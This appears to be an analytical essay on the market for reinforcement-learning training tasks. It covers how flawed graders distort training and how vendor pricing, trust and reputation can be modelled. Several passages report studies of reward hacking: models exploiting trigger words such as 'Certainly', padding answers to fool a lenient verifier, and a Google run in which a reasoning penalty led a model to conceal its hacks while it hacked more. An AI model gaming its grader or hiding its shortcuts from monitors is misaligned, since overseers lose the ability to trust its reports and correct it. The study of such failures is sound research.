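| Qwen3 8B, Python | Reverses single rollouts' results 10% of the time | 86.4 | 90.0 | Plesner and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | A 4-billion-parameter model guesses the test results | 70.4 | 90.0 | Plesner and colleagues |
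| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Gives wrong rewards on 40% of questions | 72.0 | 75.9 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Small open model, sums | Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 85.6 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Small open model, sums | Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 85.6 | Gupta and Joshi |

The 4-billion-parameter judge is the closest in the table to a cheap commercial grader. Qwen3 8B scored 48.7 before training, so it improved only about half as much with this judge as with real tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 87.1. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates.

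An erratic grader may do less harm than a consistently wrong one. Gupta and Joshi note that when a trigger word worked only half the time, the model in the arithmetic experiments didn't exploit it, because the word brought too little extra reward. They also describe a consistent flaw that arose naturally. A judging model favored answers that began with stock reasoning phrases, and when another model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

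A lab would notice a model that answers everything with "Thought Process:", but it would be less likely to notice the effect of "Certainly". In the second case the model still gets better at sums, though less than it could have, and the lab would have to train it again with a sound grader to learn that 85.6 was possible. A researcher who sees 64.3 may conclude that the tasks were mediocre or that the model is too small. This weakens the objection, because a loss can be large and still go unnoticed when nobody has trained the better model.

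### Why a count of defects misleads

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that two sets of tasks with equally many errors can have very different effects, so a buyer who compares two deliveries by counting the bad tasks in each could be misled. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for every problem, so the number of errors was always the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

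Suppose the grader accepts 97 as the answer to 7 × 8. If it rejects 97 on the other 63 problems, the model loses reward whenever it answers 97 on one of those. The same weights produce the answers to all 64 problems, so each rejection also makes 97 less likely on 7 × 8. If the grader accepts 97 everywhere, nothing makes that answer less likely.

Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the rewarded answers. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model ended with 97.4% accuracy. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% after training and accuracy was 84.0%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and the median was slightly below the starting value. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and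 colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, it made almost no difference whether a wrong answer worked on one problem or all of them.

One derivation gives an approximate rule for how training affects a wrong answer. If, where the model actually tries the answer, the grader accepts it at a higher rate than the model's overall pass rate, training tends to make it more common. Otherwise, training tends to make it less common. The rule ignores some of the ways in which problems affect each other, so it can't predict how a particular run will end.

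The rule suggests that the defect rate of purchased tasks is, by itself, little help in judging whether the defects matter. Suppose two deliveries each contain 500 coding tasks, 20 of which have defective graders (a defect rate of 4%), and a model passes 30% of the time. In the first delivery, the defective graders accept programs that have the expected outputs written into them. The model tries this equally often on all 500 tasks, so it works 4% of the time, and training discourages it because that is well below 30%. In the second delivery, the defective graders accept the trick with the 28s. The model tries that trick only on the delivery's 25 calendar tasks, where it works 80% of the time, so training encourages it.

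The SimHack experiments left a loophole in every problem, which should make a hack about as easy to learn as possible. If only one task in fifty had a loophole, a model might never learn to exploit it. A vendor that builds many tasks from one template comes closer to the dangerous case, as does a lab that uses one judging model for all its vendors' rubrics. A weakness in that judge affects every vendor's tasks, and counting defects separately for each vendor would not reveal the shared cause.

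The same logic should apply to repairs. Li and colleagues compared two ways to fix a grader that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. The better repair removed the mistakes that the model repeated across problems. Their experiment used only 64 problems and about 100,000 parameters, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a large model, but a larger model would presumably also carry habits from one task to another. Egashira and colleagues also found that more errors did not necessarily do more harm. A grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only stalled training, while one that accepted fewer near misses, spread unevenly around the right answer, could cause a collapse.

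Shared errors are at least easier for the lab to find. A reader who opens a few calendar rollouts is likely to see the trick with the 28s and can then look for it in every related task. Twenty unrelated holes would take far longer to find and would probably do less harm. The objection is therefore partly right that the defects nobody finds matter least.

### Losses that look like success

The objection fails when the lab's measurements miss the same errors as the grader. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could calculate the true score of every answer. A program allows or blocks requests based on features such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the model has to say which features decided a case. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a computer can work out exactly which ones mattered.

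They trained a model with 4 billion parameters against this exact grader and against several flawed ones. One flawed grader checked whether the listed features were enough to explain the decision but ignored needless additions. The model trained against it learned to pad its lists, in one late example naming eight features when only three mattered. The flawed grader gave the trained model's answers an average score of 0.940, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A lab with only this grader would have thought the training had succeeded. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

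An outside test could also have led the lab to conclude that its worst grader was its best, if the lab had looked only at the overall score. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules that none of the models had seen in training. The padding model got the highest overall score, 0.779, because the score rewarded it for leaving nothing out, even though needless features made up a larger share of its lists than of almost any other model's.

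Several other flaws did little or no harm. One grader used outdated rules that gave the wrong decision in about 10% of all combinations, yet the models trained with it reached 0.875 and 0.840. GRPO and similar methods compare the rollouts in a group, so training can still work with wrong scores if the grader usually ranks the better answer higher. Using a language model as judge also caused no measurable harm. By contrast, a grader that checked only whether the model had named the right decision soon gave every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. It ended up no better than before, which is easy to overlook, but the lab would still have paid for the tasks and the computing.

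Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two answers. The grader that ignored padding did so 21% of the time, and the judging model 9%. This error rate, the direction of the errors and a short trial run together predicted which kind of result each grader would produce. The amount of damage was much less predictable. In a second implementation, the grader that ignored padding again lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the first. Some of these losses were too small to distinguish from chance. A lab can use this check only if it already knows which of the two answers is better, so it needs the same outside knowledge as an audit.

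### A warning sign that faded

Training can also remove the evidence of a defect without removing the defect. Google published an example in October 2026 with its safety work on the Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces that work. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

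During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. Someone who searched the reasoning only for such words would have reported great progress. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking itself grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

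In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run. The mistake was Google's own, and no vendor was involved.

The hacks had become easier to miss, but they still left traces in the solutions, which is how Google could measure them. Anthropic traced the notes to "the reviewer" in its Mythos Preview run because the model had written the word down. If a lab penalizes such a note instead of repairing the environment that rewarded it, the note may disappear while the flaw remains, and the lab will have no reason to contact the environment's seller.

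## What hidden defects do to prices

A lab that never finds the flaws in a seller's tasks will keep paying that seller the same price as other sellers. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this can drive good sellers out of a market, using the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. A buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars on offer. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then drops, and the price falls further.

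In Akerlof's worked example, trade stops completely. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. No other price works, because the average car on offer is always worth less to a buyer than its price. If owners knew as little about their cars as buyers do, trade would go on, since they wouldn't know which cars to hold back.

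### One price for careful and careless tasks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful task is worth $2,000 to a lab and costs the vendor $1,000 to build. A careless task costs $300 to build but loses the lab $500 by wasting computing and harming the training run. If a share s of tasks are careful and the lab can't tell which, the average task is worth 2,000s − 500(1 − s), or 2,500s − 500 dollars, and the lab won't pay more than that. Careful vendors need at least $1,000 to cover their costs, so they stay only if at least 60% of tasks are careful.

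| Share of careful tasks | Most that a lab will pay per task | Careful vendor's profit | Careless vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $750 | −$250 | $450 |
| 60% | $1,000 | $0 | $700 |
| 80% | $1,500 | $500 | $1,200 |

At 50%, the careful vendors leave. The only tasks left are worth minus $500 each, so the lab stops buying, even though each task from a careful vendor would have created $1,000 of value.

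The market survives when 80% of tasks come from careful vendors. If competing labs bid the price up to $1,500, they gain $500 on each of four careful tasks and lose $2,000 on the fifth, careless one, so they break even. Careful vendors receive $500 less per task than their work is worth, and this shortfall covers the labs' losses on careless tasks.

One vendor's care hardly affects the common price. Akerlof notes that the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. If 16 of 20 equal-sized vendors are careful and one of them stops, the share of careful vendors falls from 80% to 75% and the price falls by $125. That vendor saves $700 on each task and, like the other 19, is paid $125 less for it.

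A vendor knows what review costs it, and careful vendors may leave the market if the common price doesn't cover that cost. Holes in graders that neither side knows about would not be enough to drive them away. Unlike a car owner, a vendor has little use for a task it can't sell, so once it has built a careful batch, it will accept almost any price. It would therefore leave the market before the next order instead of holding back the finished batch.

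*Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality* (Creane and Jeitschko, 2012) shows that hidden quality can also keep prices high. In its example, ten sellers offer one unit each. Five units are good and cost 2.20 each, and five are bad and cost 1.50 each. The price is 2.25, so every seller makes a profit. An eleventh seller would push the price down to about 2.03, the sellers of good units would leave, and the price would end up at 1.50, which only covers the cost of a bad unit. A firm that foresees this stays out, and the ten sellers continue to earn unusually high profits.

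Vendors of training tasks don't seem so cautious. Dozens have entered the market, and Z Finance describes Chinese founders who admit they have no technical advantage and want to try the business for half a year while labs' budgets are generous. Investors can keep such a market going for some time, and Kourabi and Patel note that an active group of vendors attracts investors who subsidize the costs. In the example with 50% careful tasks, a careful vendor could sell 10,000 tasks at a loss if its investors contributed $2.5 million. Continued trade is therefore weak evidence that prices cover the cost of careful work.

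### The case for expensive tasks

In an August 2025 essay, Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize predicted that prices would rise and that, within about a year, labs would spend a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. Mechanize sells tasks, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to build them, so the forecast suited its business.

Erdil and colleagues calculate that computing costs $480 per task for a run with 64 rollouts, and $2,400 if the task is used five times. They price computing at the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output from the model Grok 4, because a lab can't serve customers with processors it is using for training. They had seen attempts at demanding tasks take about 100,000 tokens and expected this to grow fivefold in a year, so their calculation uses 500,000. At 100,000 tokens, five uses would cost only $480, which fits their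 view that labs in 2025 were already wasting money if they spent much less than $500 on a task.

A lab needs both good tasks and computing, so spending too little on one wastes money spent on the other. For example, a lab that buys a $100 task and then spends $2,400 on training with it could waste much of the $2,400.

The cost of a rollout is the least certain part. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also treats it as reasonable to spend about as much on a task as on the computing, give or take a factor of ten. But it assumes $0.10 to $1 per rollout, where Erdil and colleagues assume $7.50. With 100 to 1,000 rollouts, the computing costs $10 to $1,000 per task, so the same principle can justify quite cheap tasks.

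Public prices haven't matched the forecast so far. In early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period, Barber and Denain heard that most tasks sold for $200 to $2,000. In November, after the period ended, 硅星人 reported a price of about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500, for the full record of a piece of office work in China. That is a different product in a different market, and no public figure covers only the tasks that labs buy for their flagship models, so the forecast could still be right about those. But Mechanize's own staff described the market differently in 2026. Niederman and colleagues write that labs prefer to buy cheaper training tasks in bulk. Erdil, who co-wrote the forecast, adds that a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, with fairly little computing.

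The argument also depends on labs being able to recognize a good task, a premise the essay doesn't defend. Suppose a sound task returns twice what the lab spends on computing, while a flawed one returns nothing. The values below are net of computing costs.

| Computing per task | Sound task's value | Flawed task's value | Average value if half are sound | Average value if 80% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
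| $480 | $480 | −$480 | $0 | $288 |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | −$2,400 | $0 | $1,440 |

More expensive computing raises the difference in value between a sound task and a flawed one from $960 to $4,800, as Erdil and colleagues would expect. At the higher computing price, a lab that could tell them apart would pay up to $2,400 for a sound task and refuse a flawed one. A lab that can't tell them apart pays their average value. If half the tasks are sound, it pays nothing in either row of the table. If 80% are sound, it pays more as computing gets more expensive, but sellers of flawed tasks receive the same increase as sellers of sound ones.

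When computing is more expensive, the lab has a stronger reason to find out which tasks are defective. A check that is worth $12 per task when each discovery saves $480 is worth $60 when each discovery saves $2,400. As computing prices rise, some checks that were too expensive will pay for themselves. The forecast is more plausible for defects that an extra hour of review would reveal than for those that no affordable check would find.

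### When a high price is evidence of quality

A buyer who can't inspect a product may take a high price as a sign that it is good. In the economic theory of price signals, this is reasonable only if a seller of bad products would lose by charging the same price. The seller can lose, for example, when some buyers can tell that the products are bad and refuse to buy them at that price.

To see how many labs must test thoroughly before a high price is a reliable sign of careful work, suppose that careless tasks still have some use. A vendor can build them for $300 each and sell them openly as careless for $600, making $300 on each. If it charges a careful vendor's price of $1,800 instead, it makes $1,500 on each task it sells, but labs that test thoroughly won't buy. Copying the high price earns less than selling openly only when these labs place more than 80% of the orders, because 20% of $1,500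 is $300. Above that level, even a lab that tests nothing can trust the high price, because the other labs' tests deter copying.

If careless tasks are worthless, as in the first example, no lab will knowingly buy them at any price. Their vendor would earn nothing by selling them honestly, so it gains from charging the same price as careful vendors as long as at least one lab doesn't test. Price is therefore a poorer guide to quality for the most damaging defects. The prospect of repeat orders could also deter the vendor, provided the lab finds the defect while it is still buying.

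An exclusive contract removes the protection that other labs' tests would give. If the only buyer doesn't test the tasks, the vendor can skip the careful work and still charge for it.

The way vendors set prices weakens the signal further. According to 硅星人, a quote depends heavily on what experts usually earn for similar work and how long they will need. The price therefore reflects the hours the vendor plans or bills, and the lab can't easily check whether anyone worked them.

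Z Finance describes a Chinese order in which the buyer's price was a poor guide to the workers' pay. A leading developer ordered 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. The main contractor subcontracted the work at 30 yuan per item, and a second firm subcontracted it again at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who wrote the items received 1.5 to 3 yuan each, at most 6% of what the developer paid. Vendors of reinforcement learning tasks also rely on contractors whom the lab may never meet, although this order was not for such tasks.

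### What else moves the price

Exclusivity alone could explain much of the spread in task prices. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusivity multiplies the price by four to five, so a $400 task would cost $1,600 to $2,000 with the same grader. Most task prices fall within a tenfold range, which leaves a factor of only about two for everything else. The premium may simply compensate the vendor for lost sales. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that selling a dataset to several labs spreads the cost of experts, software and review across their orders. A vendor that expected to sell to four or five labs would have to charge a single lab four or five times as much to earn the same revenue. The cheaper, shared task may even be better, because more buyers have had a chance to find its faults.

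Pay for experts varies just as widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered attorneys that rate. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertisements for such work, compared roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In a typical category of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In the category covering law, medicine and finance, pay ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, though part of that gap may reflect skill because the jobs are very different.

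A vendor that spends two thirds of the price of a $2,000 task on experts, roughly the share of revenue that Mercor pays out, can afford a little over three hours at $400 an hour or about 55 hours at $24 an hour. A lab that knows only the price can't tell whether it bought a short look by a specialist or a week's work by someone less qualified. Either could be better, depending on whether the grader needs legal knowledge or patient testing.

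Labs also pay for speed, and one in a hurry may pay extra for a batch that the vendor had less time to review. In China, according to Z Finance, labs sometimes change what they want every month, and suppliers with friends inside a lab can start looking for experts two weeks before their competitors. A person who buys data for leading Chinese developers told Z Finance that because chips are scarce, well-funded companies have approved budgets left to use up, so they buy more data, assuming it can't make the results worse. That assumption is wrong if some of the data has negative value, as in the first example.

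Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to defects. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, andersonbcdefg argues that a task loses its value once models have learned the skill it teaches, however well the vendor made it, and expects vendors to face competition from unemployed programmers, coding models and free public environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic deals with many vendors partly to make some kinds of environment interchangeable and so cheaper. This is sensible if the environments really are interchangeable, but if they differ in ways the lab can't see, it brings the market closer to the one Akerlof described, where good and bad products sell at the same price.

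The Information reports that individual researchers at some labs negotiate their own contracts, so two teams at one lab may pay different prices for similar work. Nobody has published the data needed to test whether more expensive tasks are better, which would include each task's price, defect rate, exclusivity terms, deadline and the kind of expert involved.

### Why evaluation tasks cost more

Niederman and colleagues report that labs pay more for an evaluation task than for a training task. They give no figures, but the comparison is useful because the two can consist of the same files and differ only in how the buyer uses them.

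Stephen Yang explains this by saying that researchers learn a lot from each result and have little time, so they want a few tasks with low-noise scores. Erdil emphasizes computing. Niederman at first supposes that a training task runs more often, since training makes many attempts at once. Erdil replies that labs often repeat each evaluation task dozens of times for every internal version of a model, because neighbouring versions differ only slightly. They agree that training uses more computing in total, but Erdil maintains that a single evaluation task uses more than a single training task.

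For example, an evaluation task attempted 24 times by each of 200 internal model versions gets 4,800 rollouts, 15 times the 320 in Mechanize's calculation for a training task. Each evaluation task is therefore worth more to the lab, which would justify a higher price by Erdil and colleagues' argument. The lab also gets far more chances to notice defects, and a surprising score gives researchers a reason to look for them. Either the task's greater value or the lab's better knowledge of its quality could explain the higher price, and the comparison can't separate the two.

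Repeated use doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the flaws. The loophole in SWE-bench Verified took 13 months to become public. But if labs recognize quality better in evaluation tasks, a careful vendor should find it easier to charge for care there. The market for evaluation tasks is much smaller, though. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered those for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

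### How far competition and sampling help

Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, a lab can examine what it is buying, compare vendors and turn down poor work. Even a weak check can keep a market from failing. If half of 100 tasks from the first example are careless, and a check finds half of those, the lab rejects 25 tasks before paying and buys the other 75. Together these are worth 50 × $2,000 − 25 × $500, or $87,500, about $1,167 each. Careful vendors can then stay in business, as long as the check costs no more than $125 for each of the 100 tasks. If checking were free, the lab would need to catch only a third of the careless tasks.

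A firm that is better than the lab at checking tasks can also profit from doing so. Akerlof describes merchants who can identify and guarantee quality, and who can earn up to the difference between what the good is worth to the buyer and to the seller. In the example, that is up to $1,000 per careful task. Labs pay the established data firms partly for quality checks. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the leaked figures reported by 茄子. But Mercor also finds and organizes experts quickly, and the margin can't be used to work out how much labs pay for each service.

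Checking a sample works only if the vendor can't predict which items the lab will check. Z Finance reports that large Chinese developers can usually check just 3 to 5% of a delivery of questions and answers, so contractors polish the first 5% and generate the rest with a script. A lab that checks only the first 5% would pay for a nearly perfect delivery. Choosing the items at random after delivery prevents this at little extra cost, though the lab must still be able to recognize flaws in the tasks it checks.

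Z Finance writes that labs often assess data by eye or with a trial on a very small model, and that one lab may praise a batch that another rejects after training on it. Both labs can be right, because a task's value depends on the model and the training recipe. If the first lab outbids the second, the higher price may only reflect how well the tasks suit its model.

If labs spend sensibly, prices contain some information about the average quality they expect. With the values in the first example, a lab that pays $1,000 for tasks it can't tell apart must believe that at least 60% of them are careful, and one that pays $1,500 must believe that at least 80% are. Its belief may be wrong, since it is based on the defects the lab has found. A lab with a budget to use up may also pay more than it believes the tasks are worth.

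## Trust, reputation and the incentive to cut corners

Prices reflect what labs believe about vendors in general, but a lab can also judge a single vendor by its past deliveries. The lab's trust in a vendor is the probability it assigns to the vendor having worked carefully. Low trust leads to duplicated checking. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* describes how the seller's reviewers check thousands of items one at a time and the buyer's reviewers then repeat the checks, because neither side trusts the other to catch every problem. Including production and feedback, one round can take months.

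A vendor's reputation could replace some of this checking. A vendor that expects to lose future orders if the lab catches it skimping has a reason to be careful even with tasks that nobody checks. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the lab is to catch the vendor. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a lab gives a new vendor a 60% chance of being careful, and the vendor delivers once a quarter. If the vendor is careless, the lab has a 20% chance of tracing each delivery's defects to it. If the vendor is careful, the lab never finds a problem. Of 100 such vendors, all 60 careful ones and about 16 of the 40 careless ones (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41) would have a clean record after four quarters. A vendor with four clean quarters therefore has a 60 in 76 chance of being careful, or about 79%.

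If the lab traces careless work only 2% of the time, about 37 of the 40 careless vendors still have a clean record after four quarters, and trust rises only to about 62%. Reaching 79% would take 44 clean quarters, or eleven years, which is longer than this market has existed.

Trust affects what the lab will pay. In the earlier pricing example, a careful task was worth $2,000 to the lab and a careless one lost it $500, so a lab with 60% trust in the vendor would pay up to $1,000. After four clean quarters, it would pay about $1,460 if it traces 20% of careless deliveries, but only about $1,050 if it traces 2%. A careful vendor therefore gains almost nothing from a clean record if the lab rarely traces defects.

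These figures assume that the lab traces a defect within the quarter. If tracing takes four quarters, the lab will have found no defects by the end of the first year, whether or not the tasks contain any.

### Why the price has to exceed the cost

A lab can trust even a vendor it knows little about if carelessness would cost that vendor more than it saves. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out the conditions under which this holds. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality and that sellers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assume that buyers tell each other everything, so a seller that cheats one buyer loses all of them in the next period.

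Even under these conditions, a seller will cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good work. Honest selling then brings no future profit, so the seller does better by cheating once and leaving. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. Good work survives only if the price is high enough that the future profit from honest selling exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith had a similar idea in 1776, when he explained the high wages of goldsmiths by the trust that customers had to place in them.

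Money the seller has already spent can serve the same purpose. Suppose a vendor spends $1 million on office-simulation software that is useless in any other trade. The vendor can recover the money only by selling tasks for years, so if labs stop buying, it loses whatever it hasn't yet recovered. A vendor that rents everything by the month can leave without such a loss.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, shows that when buyers pay more than the cost of good work, the premium compensates sellers for building up their reputation. Suppose a careful task costs $1,000 to build and a careless one $400. A new vendor has no reputation, so the lab pays it only $400 per task for its first delivery. If the vendor works carefully anyway, it loses $600 on each task. To recover this at an interest rate of 5.3% a quarter, it must earn about $32 above cost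 on each task in every later quarter. The same premium is also just enough to deter an established vendor from careless work, which would save it $600 per task once but lose it the customer a quarter later.

### The margin that keeps a vendor careful

A lab may trace a defect long after delivery, or never, and both possibilities raise the premium. To calculate by how much, let m be the vendor's margin, the price of a task minus the cost of building it carefully. Let Δ be the cost the vendor saves on each task by being careless, and let d be today's value of a dollar received next quarter. Let q be the tracing probability, the chance that the lab catches a careless delivery and knows who sold it, and let T be the tracing lag in quarters.

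A vendor that is always careful earns m per task every quarter. In today's money, this adds up to m + dm + d²m and so on, or m/(1 − d). With d = 0.95, the total is 20 times the quarterly margin.

A vendor that is always careless earns m + Δ per task until the lab traces one of its deliveries and stops buying. It sells its first T deliveries in any case, because the lab hasn't had time to trace anything. Each later sale requires the lab to have missed one more careless delivery, which happens with probability 1 − q. The careless vendor can therefore expect this many quarters of sales, again in today's money:

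(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d) + dᵀ(1 − q)/(1 − d + dq)

The careful vendor earns at least as much as the careless one if

m ≥ Δ[(1 − d + dq)/(dᵀq) − 1]

For example, suppose carelessness saves $600 per task, d is 0.95, and the lab traces 20% of careless deliveries after four quarters. The careless vendor can expect about 6.4 quarters of sales, compared with 20 for the careful one. At a margin of $284, the careful vendor earns 20 × $284 and the careless one 6.4 × $884, both about $5,680. At lower margins, the careless vendor earns more.

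| Tracing probability | Tracing lag | Least margin per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 quarter | $32 |
| 100% | 4 quarters | $137 |
| 20% | 4 quarters | $284 |
| 2% | 4 quarters | $1,941 |

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the 1983 article, treats late detection and uncertain detection separately. The formula above gives the same premium as Shapiro's in each case.

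A lab that rarely traces defects gains more from tracing more of them than from tracing them sooner. In the last row of the table, reducing the lag from four quarters to one lowers the margin from $1,941 to only $1,579, while tracing ten times as many careless deliveries lowers it to $284. If the lab traces 20% of careless deliveries but forgives the vendor half the time, each careless delivery has only a 10% chance of ending the vendor's account, and the margin rises from $284 to $468.

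A basic acceptance check also lowers the premium a lab must pay for reputation to keep vendors careful. Shapiro shows that a higher minimum standard reduces the premium for high quality because sellers can gain less by cheating. If the lab's check forces even a careless vendor to spend $700 on a task instead of $400, the vendor saves only $300 by being careless, and every margin in the table halves.

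The formula assumes that both kinds of vendor sell the same number of tasks, which probably makes the margins too low. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. A vendor that drops its quality control could therefore sell more tasks as well as save money on each. If it sells twice as many, the required margin rises from $284 to about $1,080. If it sells more than about three times as many, no margin is enough to deter it. In Klein and Leffler's example, with prompt and certain detection and a 5% interest rate, a cheating seller would have to expand about twentyfold before no margin was enough.

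### When the lab traces almost nothing

The necessary margin grows without limit as the tracing probability approaches zero. Once the probability is small, halving it nearly doubles the margin. At 0.2%, with the other figures unchanged, the vendor would need about $18,500 per task, which is more than almost any task sells for. At zero, the lab never drops the vendor for carelessness, so a higher price only makes careless sales more profitable.

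Reputation fails even before a task becomes a pure credence good, whose defects the lab never traces. If a careful task costs the vendor $1,000 and is worth $2,000 to the lab, the lab can pay a margin of at most $1,000. With a four-quarter lag, that margin keeps the vendor careful only if the lab traces at least about 4% of careless deliveries. Below that rate, the lab would have to pay more than the task is worth to keep the vendor careful.

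A vendor can have a strong incentive to be careful about one quality and little incentive to be careful about another. Suppose $200 of the $600 is for clean, well-documented code, which the lab checks at once, and $400 is for attempts to fool the grader. If the vendor skips those attempts, the lab has only a 2% chance of tracing the omission, four quarters later. The vendor therefore needs a margin of about $11 to keep the code clean but about $1,290 to keep testing the grader. At a margin of $300, it will deliver clean code and skip the attempts to fool the grader, so the clean code is not evidence of care in general.

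### Blaming the wrong vendor

So far, the lab has dropped only careless vendors. But it may also blame a careful one, for example because its own training recipe caused the damage. Let f be the chance that the lab wrongly drops a careful vendor in a given quarter, and let q now be the chance that it drops a careless one for any reason. With a lag of one quarter, the careful vendor's expected profit is m/(1 − d + df), the careless vendor's is (m + Δ)/(1 − d + dq), and the vendor stays careful if

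m ≥ Δ(1 − d + df)/(d(q − f))

At q = 0.2, raising f from 0 to 0.1 increases the margin needed to keep a vendor careful from about $158 to about $916. Wrongful blame makes being careful less valuable because a careful vendor expects fewer future sales, and so has less to lose, and because being careful does less to protect those sales. If the lab drops careful and careless vendors equally often, no margin can keep a vendor careful.

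A lab may therefore deter vendors from cutting corners more effectively by accusing fewer of them. Suppose it demands stronger evidence before dropping a vendor, so that each quarter it catches 10% of careless vendors instead of 20%, but wrongly drops 1% of careful ones instead of 10%. The margin then falls from $916 to about $418.

An accusation is also weaker evidence against a vendor than the lab might think. With q at 20%, f at 10% and initial trust of 60%, a vendor the lab has just blamed still has a 43% chance of being careful. A clean record becomes less informative too, since four clean quarters now raise trust to 71% instead of 79%.

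Reputation can still reward careful work when buyers judge quality imperfectly. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) studied markets in which buyers can't judge quality perfectly even after using the product. Good sellers still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and recommendations bring in new ones. If each quarter a lab has a 5% chance of wrongly dropping a careful vendor and a 20% chance of dropping a careless one, the careful vendor keeps the account for 20 quarters on average and the careless one for five. That difference is a substantial reward for careful work, as long as the vendor expects to stay in business long enough to benefit.

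### Vendors with short horizons

A vendor that plans to close has no future orders to protect. If the lab needs four quarters to trace a defect, the vendor can be careless in its last four deliveries without losing any sales. For the Chinese founders who told Z Finance they wanted to try the business for half a year, that would include every delivery they make.

More often, a vendor doesn't know when demand for its work will end. The discount factor d can include this risk. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that the lab will stop needing the vendor for reasons unrelated to quality, d falls from 0.95 to 0.855. With a tracing probability of 20% and a four-quarter lag, the necessary margin then rises from $284 to about $1,170. If the chance is 20% per quarter, the necessary margin is about $2,930.

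There are reasons to think this risk is high. The essay that advised founders against starting environment companies argues that suppliers of tasks are disposable. It compares them to the low-paid crowdworkers who wrote and ranked chatbot conversations until studies in 2023 found that language models did some of this work better. The Information also sees no lasting advantage that would protect these startups from competitors. Labs are also taking over some of the work themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

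But a vendor can outlast its products, as data firms such as Mercor and Surge did when they moved into training tasks. When the skill that a task teaches becomes obsolete, the vendor's reputation can still help it sell new kinds of tasks. So the argument about disposability applies better to small firms with one specialty, such as building copies of websites, than to firms that organize experts in many fields.

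A vendor with a bad reputation may also return under a new name, a possibility Klein and Leffler rule out by assumption. The Information reports that data startups can go from nothing to $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly, so starting again may not take long. According to *Minding the Data Quality Gap*, some freelancers have already done something similar, using several accounts and disguising their internet connections to pass as different people working for different subcontractors.

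The best protection against this is to make newcomers start at a low price, as in Shapiro's model. A vendor that has to sell its first delivery of carefully made tasks for $400 each loses $600 per task whenever it starts again. A lab that pays newcomers the full price removes this cost. But a low starting price also deters honest newcomers, especially small ones that can't afford an initial loss.

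### Buyers who look at the price first

All these calculations assume that buyers act on what they know about a seller. Experiments suggest that buyers often focus more on the price. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2015) found that price competition made markets less efficient because buyers focused too little on reputation. Details are in *Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007), an early version of the study.

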